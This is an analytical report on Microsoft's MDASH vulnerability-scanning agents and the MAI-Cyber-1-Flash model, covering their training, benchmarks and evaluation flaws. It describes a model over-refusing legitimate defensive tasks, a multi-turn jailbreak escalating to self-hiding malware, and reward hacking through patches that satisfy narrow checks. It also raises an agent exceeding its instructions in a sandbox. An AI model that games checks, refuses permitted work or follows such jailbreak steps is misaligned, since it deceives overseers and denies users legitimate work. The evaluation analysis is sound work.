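DARPA's competition is a better guide to how well AI systems find and repair flaws without help. In the 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them.

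MDASH's rate will probably differ. The DARPA total counts a flaw as patched if any of seven systems repaired it, so a company using a single system should expect fewer successes. Planted flaws in public code may also be easier to repair than old ones in Windows, where other companies' software may depend on the existing behaviour. But models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and an engineer at Microsoft can correct a draft that is nearly right.

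### From MDASH to Perception

In July 2026 Microsoft introduced Project Perception, a system of agents that help defend a company's whole network. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* divides them into three teams. Red agents look for ways into the network, blue agents investigate and decide which risks matter, and green agents take corrective action. Microsoft chose software vulnerability management as Perception's first scenario, and MDASH is the team of agents for it.

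Kim described MDASH as an early step in this process, before Perception checks MDASH's findings against the company's network. For the playlist program, a red agent might look for a route from the internet to a server that opens playlists. If it found one, a blue agent could raise the finding's priority and a green agent could coordinate the repair.

Microsoft renamed the system Microsoft Perception and announced its general release at its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026. Security teams set the priorities and approve critical actions, according to Microsoft (2026). In *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, Kovacs (2026) lists four blue team agents and a Recon Agent as generally available, and integrations and a feature called vulnerability shielding as still in preview.

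Vulnerability shielding covers the period before a machine is patched. The need for it is growing, partly because AI finds flaws faster than before. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) reports 1,413 CVEs for October 2026, the largest Patch Tuesday on record. Attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, while organisations often take days or weeks to install a patch.

Shielding temporarily protects the vulnerable system and is meant to use the narrowest protection that will work. For the playlist website, that might mean blocking uploads with long titles while everything else keeps running. Shielding is on by default in Defender, and during an active attack it applies controls without waiting for a person. Code changes follow a stricter rule, since a developer decides what to merge. The difference is reasonable if the protection is easy to remove and waiting would give the attacker time, but a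 badly chosen block could still take a working service offline.

### Availability and price

Perception's general release does not make MDASH generally available. The most recent announcements of MDASH itself are of previews, and in mid-November Wolf and Cochran were still using its codename and describing their open-source work as a pilot. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Product | Status | Who can use it |
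|---|---|---|
| MDASH | Expanded preview since 2 June | Eligible organisations, through a Microsoft account representative |
| MDASH in Azure Government | Preview since 8 September | Selected US government customers and authorised partners |
| Link between Defender and GitHub Code Security | Generally available | Customers of both products |
| Microsoft Perception | Generally available since 17 November, with some features in preview | Microsoft security customers |
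| Vulnerability shielding | Preview | Defender customers |

Microsoft gave no list price for MDASH when it expanded the preview. It asked interested organisations to contact their account representatives.

The preview includes some large consulting and technology firms. Accenture is one of a select group of partners helping to shape the system, and Microsoft also quotes executives at PwC and Insight. Their comments are favourable but general. The PwC executive was speaking from "early discussions and exposure", and none of the three says how many flaws were found or fixed.

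### Controlling access to unpatched flaws

An unpatched finding with a working proof gives an attacker most of what they need. Anyone who saw the report on `read_title` could copy the crashing file and start turning it into an exploit. The link between Defender and GitHub therefore uses role-based access controls, so only authorised people can view findings and act on them. A company could let its security lead see every finding and the playlist developers see only those in their own code.

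The fix can also reveal the flaw, because anyone can usually read an open-source project's pull requests. An attacker who notices a proposed length check in `read_title` learns where to look, perhaps weeks before most users have the new version. Private reports like those in the GitHub pilot let maintainers prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public, but they also need somewhere private to work on it.

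Source code also needs protection, especially a government's. In Azure Government, MDASH runs in a separate cloud staffed by screened US persons. ExecutiveBiz, a news site for government contractors, reports that MDASH uses models there from a Microsoft service authorised at FedRAMP High, the most demanding level of the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

Commercial customers have less information. When Microsoft expanded the preview in June, it described the access roles but not how MDASH keeps one customer's code and findings separate from another's. It also did not specify whether the machines that build and run proofs of concept can connect to the internet. This is worth asking about before joining the preview, because those machines run vulnerable programs on inputs designed to break them. In a sandbox without internet access, a program that went wrong or an agent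 that exceeded its instructions would be much less likely to reach other systems or send the customer's code elsewhere.

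## The July 2026 upgrade: a small security model for most of the work

Microsoft filled both gaps on 27 July 2026, when Suleyman and Gallot wrote that MDASH isolates customers from one another and runs code in sandboxes with no internet access. Their post was mainly about a new model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which now does most of the work in MDASH.

Much of that work is repetitive. Nearly every time an agent reads code, it finds nothing, so paying for a leading model each time is wasteful if a cheaper one would do. The risk is that a missed flaw could go unnoticed, because the model returns the same empty result when the code is sound.

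### A large model that runs like a small one

According to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the model has 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 5 billion of them for any one token.

It can do this because it is a sparse mixture of experts. In an ordinary dense model, every token passes through every layer in full. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. The router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. The next token may go to different experts.

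The router learns during training which experts to use, and the resulting pattern rarely matches categories that a person would choose. The experts therefore differ from MDASH's specialist agents, because nobody assigns one expert to double frees and another to race conditions.

A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token. That is about 10 billion for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and about 274 billion, or 27 times as many, for a dense model with 137 billion parameters. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash doesn't save memory, though, because the router might pick any expert for the next token, so the hardware has to hold them all. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 137 gigabytes and needs at least two of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (Suleyman, 2026) reports that Microsoft runs it on H100s. It therefore doesn't need the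 newest and most expensive hardware.

The model reads and writes only text, and its context window is 256,000 tokens. If a line of C takes about ten tokens, the window holds roughly 25,000 lines, minus the space taken by the agent's instructions, tool results and the model's own reasoning. The six files behind the IKEEXT flaw might fit, but the Windows kernel would not, so the model still depends on MDASH's prepare stage to select the code it should read.

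### How Microsoft trained it

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a security version of a coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, which came from a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distilling other companies' models. It is much larger than the two models derived from it, with 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

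Microsoft started the coding model from a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1, according to its *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026). Neither model card explains how Microsoft got from a trillion parameters to 137 billion. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) may offer a clue, because it lists some "RKLD" data. RKLD often stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure developers use when training a small model to imitate a larger one.

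Microsoft trained the coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, on about two million synthetic tasks, moving from simple to complex, and then in more than 150,000 practice environments. This training led the model to give short answers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Microsoft reports that it solved 71.6% of the tasks with an average of 10,800 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solved 66.6% with 27,300. Microsoft's training data included variants of SWE-Bench, so its model's score may be inflated, but the short answers are still useful because MDASH needs so many of them.

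The security training added four kinds of task: preparing a repository, scanning it for vulnerabilities, generating proofs of concept and writing patches. General datasets contain few examples of this work, so Microsoft also generated synthetic tasks. One could make such a task by deleting a program's check on the length of a title and asking the model to find the flaw. The answer is known in advance, but such a flaw may be easier to find than one that has survived years of review.

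Microsoft also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Neither the model card nor the data summary specifies which version Microsoft used. In one common version, the model might try eight times to write a playlist that overflows the array in `read_title`. If AddressSanitizer reports the overflow for two of the eight files, the average score is 2/8, or 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it, and training adjusts the parameters in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to write example answers, but the files have to be run to score them, so Microsoft used environments with real programs in them.

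This kind of training depends heavily on how the system checks the answers. If the only check for a patch were to run the original 200-byte title again, a patch that refused only titles of exactly 200 bytes would get full marks, and the model would learn to write more like it. Scanning is also difficult to mark, because a model would lose marks for reporting a real flaw that was missing from the answer key. Microsoft has not described its checks for any of the four kinds of task.

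Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that his group worked with the Microsoft AI team on the reinforcement learning environment and discussed how a security model could make parts of MDASH more efficient. The group also supplied data from past scans of Microsoft's internal projects. With this data, the model could learn things about private code that it would never learn from GitHub. It could also learn earlier agents' mistakes, for example if the data included real flaws that those agents had dismissed as false alarms.

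Suleyman and Gallot call data Microsoft's "deepest advantage", citing more than 100 trillion security signals a day and a long record of real exploits and repairs. Microsoft's data summary doesn't mention these signals. The only user data it lists are prompts from people on GitHub Copilot's individual plans who had not opted out, and Microsoft answered "no" when asked whether it had used any sources outside the listed categories. The summary also omits Kim's past scans, perhaps because Microsoft used them to build the synthetic tasks and counted them in that category. The daily signals may matter more for later models than for this one.

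Microsoft also made limited use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to label training data, judge its quality and write descriptions of public code.

### Which tasks go to GPT-5.4

The new model can work in most stages of the pipeline. Microsoft lists discovery, validation, triage and patching among its tasks. In CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the launch event, Suleyman says the model finds and patches flaws and confirms that the fixes work.

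The remaining tasks go to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot call them "exceptionally hard", while David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI security, describes them in Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* as more computationally intensive. Microsoft has not published the rule MDASH uses to identify these tasks in advance.

The simplest method would be to choose the model for each task in advance, so that, for example, GPT-5.4 always builds the proofs for kernel drivers. This would fit Microsoft's account of Project Perception, in which researchers test models on real security work and match each task to a model by quality, reliability, latency and cost.

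MDASH could instead try the small model first and pass on whatever it fails to do. That should work well in the prove stage, where AddressSanitizer either reports the overflow or doesn't, but it would work badly in the scan stage. If the small model read `read_title` and reported nothing, there would be no failure to pass on, so MDASH would not send the function to GPT-5.4 unless another agent read it too.

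The rule, whatever it is, determines which model an agent runs on, while the router that Microsoft added in June determines whether the agent runs at all.

Giving one model so much of the work may also weaken the debate over each finding, which is most useful when the debater and the auditor run on different models. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash can do both jobs, so in many debates the two sides may now run on the same model and miss the same things. Microsoft could reduce this problem by using GPT-5.4 for doubtful findings, but it has not said whether it does.

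Microsoft still depends on OpenAI for the hardest tasks, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*. Suleyman argues that every model in a system like this should be replaceable, because a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical change could make any of them unavailable.

### 80%, 90% or 95% of the work

Microsoft and its executives have described the small model's share in several ways:

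| Figure | Who gave it | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Microsoft, in the model card | The existing models in MDASH that it replaced |
| Up to 90% | Suleyman and Gallot | Tasks |
| Up to 90% | Suleyman, as reported by CBINEWS | Queries |
| Roughly 95% | Weston, as reported by Axios | The work that MDASH does |

The 80% figure is the hardest to interpret. Suleyman and Gallot compare costs against an earlier setup with three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex), and 80% of three isn't a whole number. Microsoft may mean that it replaced four models in a panel of five, or that it moved about 80 of every 100 agents to the new model. Either way, the figure doesn't show how much work each model or agent did.

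Suleyman and Gallot wrote that Microsoft designed the model to handle "up to" 90% of the tasks, so the figure is a design target and an upper limit. The Decoder reported it without the "up to", but a scan in which the small model did 70% of the tasks would also fit the original wording.

The small model's share of the tasks can also be very different from its share of the computing. Suppose it does 900 of a scan's 1,000 tasks, and GPT-5.4 does the other 100, each of which takes five times as many tokens. The small model then does 90% of the tasks but processes about 64% of the tokens (900 of every 1,400).

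Weston's 95% is above the 90% ceiling, so either he was measuring something else or one of the figures is imprecise. He probably didn't mean the share of tokens, because harder tasks usually use more tokens, which would put the small model's share below 90%. He may have been thinking of a particular scan or giving a reporter a rough number. The figures all suggest that the small model handles most requests, but they are too vague for calculating the cost of a scan.

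### The model on its own

Microsoft also tested MAI-Cyber-1-Flash outside MDASH, using what it calls a "lightweight terminal harness". Presumably the model received a task and a command line, without the call graph, plugins and debaters that MDASH would supply. Microsoft reports these results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real vulnerabilities in web applications | 0.314 |
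| CyberSecEval4, threat intelligence | Analysing information about attackers and their methods | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4, malware analysis | Working out what malicious software does | 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The whole job of a cyber reasoning system | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits for kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | 0 in all three categories |

The best result is on CRSBench, the closest of these tests to what MDASH does. Microsoft adds the note "POV=1200" without explaining it. In DARPA's competition, POV stood for "proof of vulnerability", so 1,200 could be a number of proofs or a time limit for producing them.

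MDASH needs only an input that triggers a flaw, not an exploit, to prove the flaw exists, so the security model's zeros on ExploitGym are not a major problem for that step. They are a bigger problem for Kim's plan to test patches by attacking them, because another model would have to write the exploits.

These results might reflect a lack of skill or a refusal to try. Microsoft tested the release version, which had been through safety training that discourages offensive tasks. But CVEBench also involves exploiting vulnerabilities, and the model scored 0.314 there, so it can't be refusing every such request. Microsoft hasn't published a refusal count or results from before the safety training, either of which would help show which explanation is right.

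Comparing these scores with the combined system's 95.95% on CyberGym can't show whether MDASH and GPT-5.4 supply most of the skill, because the benchmarks are different. A model that does poorly at malware analysis, for instance, may still be good at spotting a missing length check.

A fairer test would run the small model on CyberGym in three setups: with the light harness, inside MDASH, and inside MDASH with GPT-5.4. Microsoft has published a score only for the full combination. It also hasn't published MAI-Code-1-Flash's scores on the benchmarks in the table, so outsiders can't tell how much the security training improved the coding model.

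GPT-5.4 could matter much more than its share of the tasks suggests. Suppose finding and proving a certain kind of flaw takes ten tasks, one of which is too hard for the small model. The small model would do 90% of the tasks, but the system couldn't prove any of those flaws without GPT-5.4.

### Safety training and tests

Microsoft trained the model to carry out defensive tasks, such as patching, and not offensive ones, such as deploying malware. It also trained the model to forget material that could help with harm unrelated to security, including weapons development and self-harm.

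Microsoft chose to make its first security model cautious. It says the model's safeguards may intervene when a request is ambiguous, lacks context or resembles harmful activity, even if the user is trying to defend a system. Many of MDASH's normal tasks could fit that description. In the prove stage, an agent asks for a file that will corrupt a program's memory, and in the debate, one persona argues like an exploit writer.

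A person whose request was refused could explain its purpose and try again, but in an automated scan the refusal might go unnoticed, and the report could list a real flaw without a proof. Microsoft says it may adjust the balance as it learns more, but it has not published a refusal rate or said whether MDASH sends refused tasks to GPT-5.4.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, began its assessment with benchmarks covering malware generation, vulnerability discovery in critical infrastructure, complete exploit development and long, multi-step tasks. The team ran them on a network isolated from the internet and Microsoft's production systems. The model card gives no scores for this part of the assessment, unless the zeros on ExploitGym belong to it.

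The team then automated its attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent. Over several turns, an attacker might ask for a harmless program that copies files, then for a version that starts when the computer does, and then for one that hides itself. The team's system drew on more than one million multi-turn jailbreak conversations, and it generated attacks and adapted them as it went. Microsoft has not said how often the attacks succeeded, so the number of conversations doesn't show how well the model resisted.

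Security experts also tested the model by hand in realistic workflows with people involved throughout. They checked whether someone could combine several of its outputs into something more dangerous than any single output.

An independent organisation also assessed the model and reported no critical-severity findings. Microsoft has not named the assessor or published its report, and the model card doesn't specify how much time or access the assessor had. "Critical" is normally the highest severity level, so the result doesn't rule out serious problems one level down.

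Microsoft also restricts the model to "verified defenders" working through MDASH, according to its product page, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, and monitors how they use it. For one kind of misuse, these controls matter more than resistance to jailbreaks. Someone who passed the checks under false pretences could ask MDASH to find vulnerabilities in an open-source program, and they wouldn't need to trick the model because that is what the system is for.

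According to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry, Microsoft announced a newer model on 17 November with a context window of one million tokens, four times that of an interim version 1.1. From mid-December 2026, it will automatically replace the existing model for eligible customers who use MDASH's "MAI profile". Customers who have tested how well the current model handles their code, and how often it refuses, will need to repeat those tests.

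## Tests on Microsoft code with known flaws

In May 2026, before the June rebuild and the move to a smaller model, Microsoft tested MDASH on code with flaws the company already knew about. One test used a driver with planted flaws. The other used old versions of two Windows components to check whether MDASH would find the flaws that had since been discovered in them.

### A driver with 21 planted flaws

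The driver, StorageDrive, is a sample that Microsoft uses in job interviews for offensive security researchers, who attack software to find its weaknesses. According to Microsoft's launch post, it contains 21 planted flaws, including use-after-frees in kernel memory, mishandled integers, locking errors and missing checks on IOCTLs, the commands that ordinary programs send to a driver.

Microsoft chose StorageDrive because it has never published the code. A model trained on a public program may also have been trained on its bug reports and patches, so it could name a flaw from memory without being able to find one in unfamiliar code. When flaws are planted, a tester can also check any report that doesn't match one of them to see whether it is a false alarm or an accidental flaw.

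With its default settings, MDASH found all 21 flaws and reported no false positives. Microsoft specifies that this was the result "in this run". Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so another scan might have missed a flaw or reported a false positive. Microsoft hasn't published a second scan or said whether the team had already used StorageDrive while developing MDASH. If the team had scanned it before and fixed the causes of any misses, a perfect score would be much less impressive.

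Microsoft concludes that MDASH "can approximate professional offensive researchers". The test is weak evidence for that, because Microsoft gives no scores for human candidates. An interview exercise also has to be solvable by a good candidate in the time available, so it is unlikely to include a flaw like the double free in IKEEXT, which is spread over six files. And planting a flaw often means making a small change to correct code, so the surrounding code may still show what is missing.

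For comparison, the finalists in DARPA's competition together found 86% of the planted flaws, using 2025 models. MDASH's higher score could come from a better harness, newer models or an easier driver. Microsoft could have separated the harness's effect from that of the models by testing the same models on StorageDrive without MDASH. This test would be useful because a model can find real flaws with very little help. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Heelan describes finding a new flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code with OpenAI's o3 model, using no tools or agent framework.

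### Old versions of two Windows components

Microsoft tested MDASH on flaws that got into Windows by accident, using records from the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of vulnerabilities in the company's products. It ran MDASH on pre-fix copies of two components and counted how many of the confirmed flaws MDASH rediscovered.

In one component, the log-file driver `clfs.sys`, for which Microsoft wrote a plugin, MDASH found 96% of 28 cases spanning five years, which works out to 27. In the other, `tcpip.sys`, which handles Windows' internet traffic, it found all seven cases, also spanning five years.

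Old cases are useful tests because the flaws mattered in practice. For example, Google Project Zero's *CVE-2023-28252* analyses a flaw in `clfs.sys` that gave an attacker higher privileges, and links to a sample of an exploit for it. MSRC also confirms flaws that researchers report before anyone has exploited them, so Microsoft slightly overstates when it calls the MSRC database the ground truth for what real attackers exploited. But Microsoft had to fix these flaws, and both components had been heavily reviewed, so a system that finds them is doing more than listing theoretical weaknesses.

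Microsoft leaves out several details that could change the scores. It doesn't say what counted as a rediscovery, so MDASH may have had to produce a working proof each time, or only to name the right function. It also doesn't say how many scans it ran, and a flaw that one scan misses may turn up in another. It is unclear whether the 28 and seven cases were all the confirmed flaws from those years or a selection.

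### What such small samples support

Even with every detail settled, 21, 28 and seven are small numbers. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of the recall rates that would fit each result:

| Code | Flaws found | Recall | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive | 21 of 21 | 100% | 84–100% |
| `clfs.sys` | 27 of 28 | 96% | 82–99.9% |
| `tcpip.sys` | 7 of 7 | 100% | 59–100% |

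These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. For a perfect score, the lower end is the recall *p* that would produce a perfect score 2.5% of the time. For StorageDrive, *p*²¹ = 0.025, so *p* is about 0.84. For `tcpip.sys`, *p*⁷ = 0.025, so *p* is about 0.59. With one miss in 28, the lower end solves *p*²⁸ + 28*p*²⁷(1 − *p*) = 0.025, and the upper end solves *p*²⁸ = 0.975.

The `tcpip.sys` result is therefore the weakest evidence of the three, despite being a perfect score. A system that found 90% of such flaws would find all seven almost half the time (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). With 21 flaws, the same system would find them all only about one time in nine.

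The uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate, because they are accurate only if each flaw is an independent draw from the kind of flaw one cares about. If a programmer made the same mistake in five places in `clfs.sys`, an agent that recognised it once would probably recognise it every time, and the five cases would provide little more evidence than one. The StorageDrive flaws aren't a sample of Windows flaws, so their interval applies only to other flaws like the ones in that driver.

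Microsoft describes the tests on old versions as retrospective and covering a limited number of cases, and says they show that MDASH would have been useful had it existed at the time. The results don't by themselves mean that MDASH will find "the next 38 bugs in CLFS" at the same rate. Microsoft points to the new flaws MDASH found in Windows as evidence of how it will perform in future.

### Possible leakage from the old cases

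Even the claim that MDASH would have been useful at the time depends on no information about the test cases having leaked into the system. Such leakage could have happened in several ways.

The source code of `clfs.sys` is private, but researchers have published detailed accounts of its flaws. STAR Labs' *My `Blind Date` with CVE-2025-29824* (2025) works out the cause of a use-after-free in the driver by comparing the patched and unpatched versions. Training on this account, or on Google Project Zero's, might make a model more likely to look for flaws in the right part of the driver. This problem affects the tests on Windows components but not the StorageDrive test.

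The answers could have reached MDASH more directly through its specialist agents, which the team built from past CVEs and their patches. Microsoft hasn't published a list of those CVEs. If one of them was among the 28 CLFS cases, an agent's instructions may have already contained the answer. The team also creates new agents from flaws that MDASH misses, which is a sensible way to improve a scanner but spoils a test if the team then scores the scanner on the same flaws.

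The CLFS plugin raises a similar question. Giving MDASH knowledge of the log format is fair, because Microsoft's engineers could have supplied it at any time in those five years. But if the plugin's developers kept adjusting it until MDASH found particular old flaws, the 96% would partly reflect that tuning. The plugin can't explain the `tcpip.sys` result, but that result is based on only seven cases.

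Microsoft hasn't said whether it held back any of the 35 cases while building the agents and the plugin. According to its June post, the team didn't use existing collections of fuzzing inputs for CyberGym because they might contain known proofs of concept. Microsoft has described no such precaution for the Windows tests. That makes 96% a poor guide to how MDASH would do on flaws its builders had never studied, though it doesn't show that leakage happened.

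A cut-off date would give a cleaner test. Microsoft could build the agents and the plugin only from flaws patched before 2025, use models whose training data ended by then, and count how many later flaws the system found. It could also use flaws made public since May. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-62728* describes one in `clfs.sys` that Microsoft patched on 11 August 2026. The driver reads a block's sector count twice, and an attacker can change the value between reads. Microsoft could run the May version of MDASH on the driver as it stood in May and see whether it reports this flaw. A year or two of such cases would make a good test, though one alone would prove little.

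### Unknown flaws and false alarms

The August flaw also shows that recall on real software can only be measured against known flaws. It was presumably not among the 28 cases, so if it was already in the old versions of the driver, finding or missing it would not have changed the score. The list of known flaws for `tcpip.sys` was probably even less complete, since ten of the 16 new Windows flaws in the launch post were in that driver, more than the seven in the five-year test.

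Suppose an old version of a driver contained 15 flaws, seven of which are now known, and MDASH found those seven and three of the others. Its recall would be 100% by Microsoft's measure, but its true recall would be 67%. True recall could well be lower than measured recall because the flaws people haven't found yet may be harder to find.

A list of known flaws covering five years is likely to be missing many, because flaws can go unnoticed for years. Pebblebed analyzed about 125,000 bug fixes in the Linux kernel and found that bugs went unnoticed for 2.1 years on average, and one for 20.7 years. The average may not apply to security flaws in Windows, since most kernel bugs aren't vulnerabilities.

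The tests on old versions also leave out false positives, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many reports MDASH made about `clfs.sys` to find those 27 flaws. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft published neither MDASH's false positive rates nor the number of candidate findings behind the 16 new CVEs.

False alarms on old code are harder to count than hits, because a report that matches no known flaw may describe a real flaw that was previously unknown. But Microsoft's engineers could check a random sample of the unmatched reports by hand.

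MDASH's zero false alarms on StorageDrive don't establish how often it would raise them on real code. Microsoft hasn't given the driver's length, but if it has 5,000 lines and MDASH averages one false alarm per 10,000 lines, about 61% of StorageDrive scans would produce no false alarms. At the same rate, a scan of a million lines of Windows would produce about 100. Real code also has far fewer flaws for its size than a driver with 21 planted in it, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the reports.

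### How others measure recall and false positives

Pebblebed's Linux project includes VulnBERT, a small model that judges whether a change to the kernel introduces a bug. VulnBERT caught 92.2% of a held-out set of bugs from 2024, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. An ordinary version of CodeBERT, a model for analysing code, had a false positive rate of 48%.

That 1.2% is the share of sound changes that VulnBERT wrongly flags, not the share of its alarms that are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes introduce a bug. VulnBERT would catch 92 of them and also flag about 119 of the 9,900 sound changes, so more than half of its alarms would be false. VulnBERT's task is easier than MDASH's in one respect, because it judges one change at a time and doesn't have to explain or trigger the bug. The two recall figures therefore can't show which system is better, but Pebblebed's test is better designed.

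Reviewing reports by hand is another way to measure false positives. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The share of reviewed candidates that proved real would be a good estimate for the rest if the reviewers chose them at random, but too high if they started with the most promising.

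The answer also depends on who reviews the reports. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, a report of 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and 44 as low, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the maintainers did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, although Anthropic claimed a 94.2% true positive rate across its work.

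Both figures could be right. Anthropic's covers many other projects, and some of the rejected reports may describe real mistakes that curl's maintainers don't consider security problems. With StorageDrive, the people who planted the flaws had already decided what counted as a security problem.

The closest thing to such a test for MDASH is the open-source pilot described by Wolf and Cochran, which led to 99 private reports. People did much of the filtering. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates and seven FORGE researchers then checked findings by hand, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, so at least that many reports (about 56%) were good enough to act on. The share may rise as maintainers work through the rest.

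The Linux kernel's maintainers have given a similar verdict. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes 59 reports from research with MDASH that led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs. But in both projects, the maintainers judged only the reports that Microsoft's researchers chose to send, so the results don't measure how many false alarms a customer would have to sort through after running MDASH alone.

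## CyberGym scores and how they were counted

CyberGym is public, and many companies report scores on it, so it allows a direct comparison between MDASH and its rivals. Nobody outside Microsoft can rerun the tests on StorageDrive and the old Windows drivers, because that code is private. Microsoft's CyberGym scores for MDASH range from 86.3% to 96.55%, largely because the company used different definitions of success.

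### How the benchmark works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,507 tasks based on past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The researchers, at UC Berkeley, took the vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed important open-source programs since 2016 and found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that exposed each flaw and reruns it on new versions of the program until it no longer causes a crash. When the crashes stop, the fix must be among the last day's changes. The researchers found it by binary search, repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding half of the remaining candidates. This gave them the program just before and just after the fix, the fix itself, and an input that triggers the flaw.

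GPT-4.1 wrote the description of each flaw by rephrasing the message the developers wrote with the fix. It was also used to discard cases in which the message was too vague or covered several fixes. People checked a sample of 300 and judged the filter's precision to be 96%.

The programs are large, with a median of 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code in an earlier version of the paper (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The median description has only 24 words, and the median fix changes seven lines.

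The benchmark has four levels, and level 0 is the hardest:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched source code |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | The same, plus a record of which functions were running when the known input crashed the program |
| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the patched code |

Most published scores, including MDASH's 88.45% in May, are for level 1. If the playlist program were a level 1 task, the agent might get the description "The title reader does not check the title's length, which can cause a buffer overflow." It would also get a working copy of the unpatched program with a sanitizer built in. The agent could submit a file, see whether the program crashed, and try again.

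The benchmark scores a file by running it on both versions of the program. A file with a 200-byte title should crash the old version but not the patched one. If the file instead has an overlong album name, it will crash both versions, because the fix changed only `read_title`. At level 1 the agent isn't given the patched program, so it can't run this comparison itself.

The comparison can still be wrong. Suppose the developers had also made the program reject damaged files earlier. A damaged file with a long album name would then crash only the old version, and the benchmark would wrongly count it as reproducing the title flaw.

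### Reproducing a flaw and finding one

Level 1 tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw that somebody has already found and described. The description replaces much of the scan stage, since an agent that knows it is looking for an unchecked title length doesn't need to search several hundred thousand lines for any kind of flaw.

Every task also contains a real flaw, so a level 1 score doesn't measure how often MDASH would raise a false alarm on sound code. Wang and colleagues needed flaws that a sanitizer could detect, so the tasks cover memory errors, nearly all of them in C and C++. They don't test whether a system can find other kinds of flaws, such as a missing permission check.

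Reproducing a known flaw can still be hard. The paper cites research in which human experts took about five hours to do it from a public report. The researchers preferred reproduction partly because measuring discovery takes so much computing time. Earlier work on fuzzing recommends 30 runs of 24 hours each for a single test. For 188 programs, that would be 5,640 machine-days, not including the cost of running a language model.

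Some evidence suggests that models better at one of the two skills are also better at the other. Wang and colleagues report on the benchmark's website that they gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects with no vulnerability descriptions. GPT-5 found 22 confirmed new vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 found seven. The projects included 1,748 separate programs, so GPT-5 found about one new vulnerability for every 80 programs it examined. GPT-5 had also done better at level 1, scoring 22.0% against GPT-4.1's 9.4%, but two models are too few to establish how closely the skills are related.

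### MDASH's five scores

Microsoft has published these results for MDASH:

| Date in 2026 | Models | Score | Tasks solved | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Generally available models, not named | 88.45% | 1,333 | Probably target |
| June | Same models as in May, with a rebuilt pipeline | 96.55% | 1,455 | Any-crash |
| 27 July | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% | 1,446 | Any-crash |
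| 13 August | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 90.4% | About 1,362 | Target |
| 13 August | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | About 1,301 | Final-submission |

Microsoft had announced the June score by its Build conference on 2 June, according to Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times*, and published the analysis behind it two weeks later. Microsoft also projected scores of 97.8% to 98.1% with newer models by rerunning only the 52 tasks that MDASH had missed and assuming the other 1,455 would still succeed.

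Microsoft has stated a counting rule for every score except the May one. It announced that score, 88.45%, as the highest on CyberGym's leaderboard, and in mid-May Wang and colleagues defined the leaderboard score as the percentage of target vulnerabilities that an agent reproduced. Microsoft's description of MDASH's failures also fits that definition, because it includes findings in the wrong part of the code.

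Some doubt remains about the score because companies ran the benchmark themselves and reported their own results, as GeekWire noted. According to Microsoft's launch post, the agents submitted inputs and retrieved "flags", the benchmark's tokens of success. If the agents received a flag for crashing the unpatched program, and Microsoft counted flags, the 88.45% would include any such crash, whether or not the target vulnerability caused it.

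### What counts as a success

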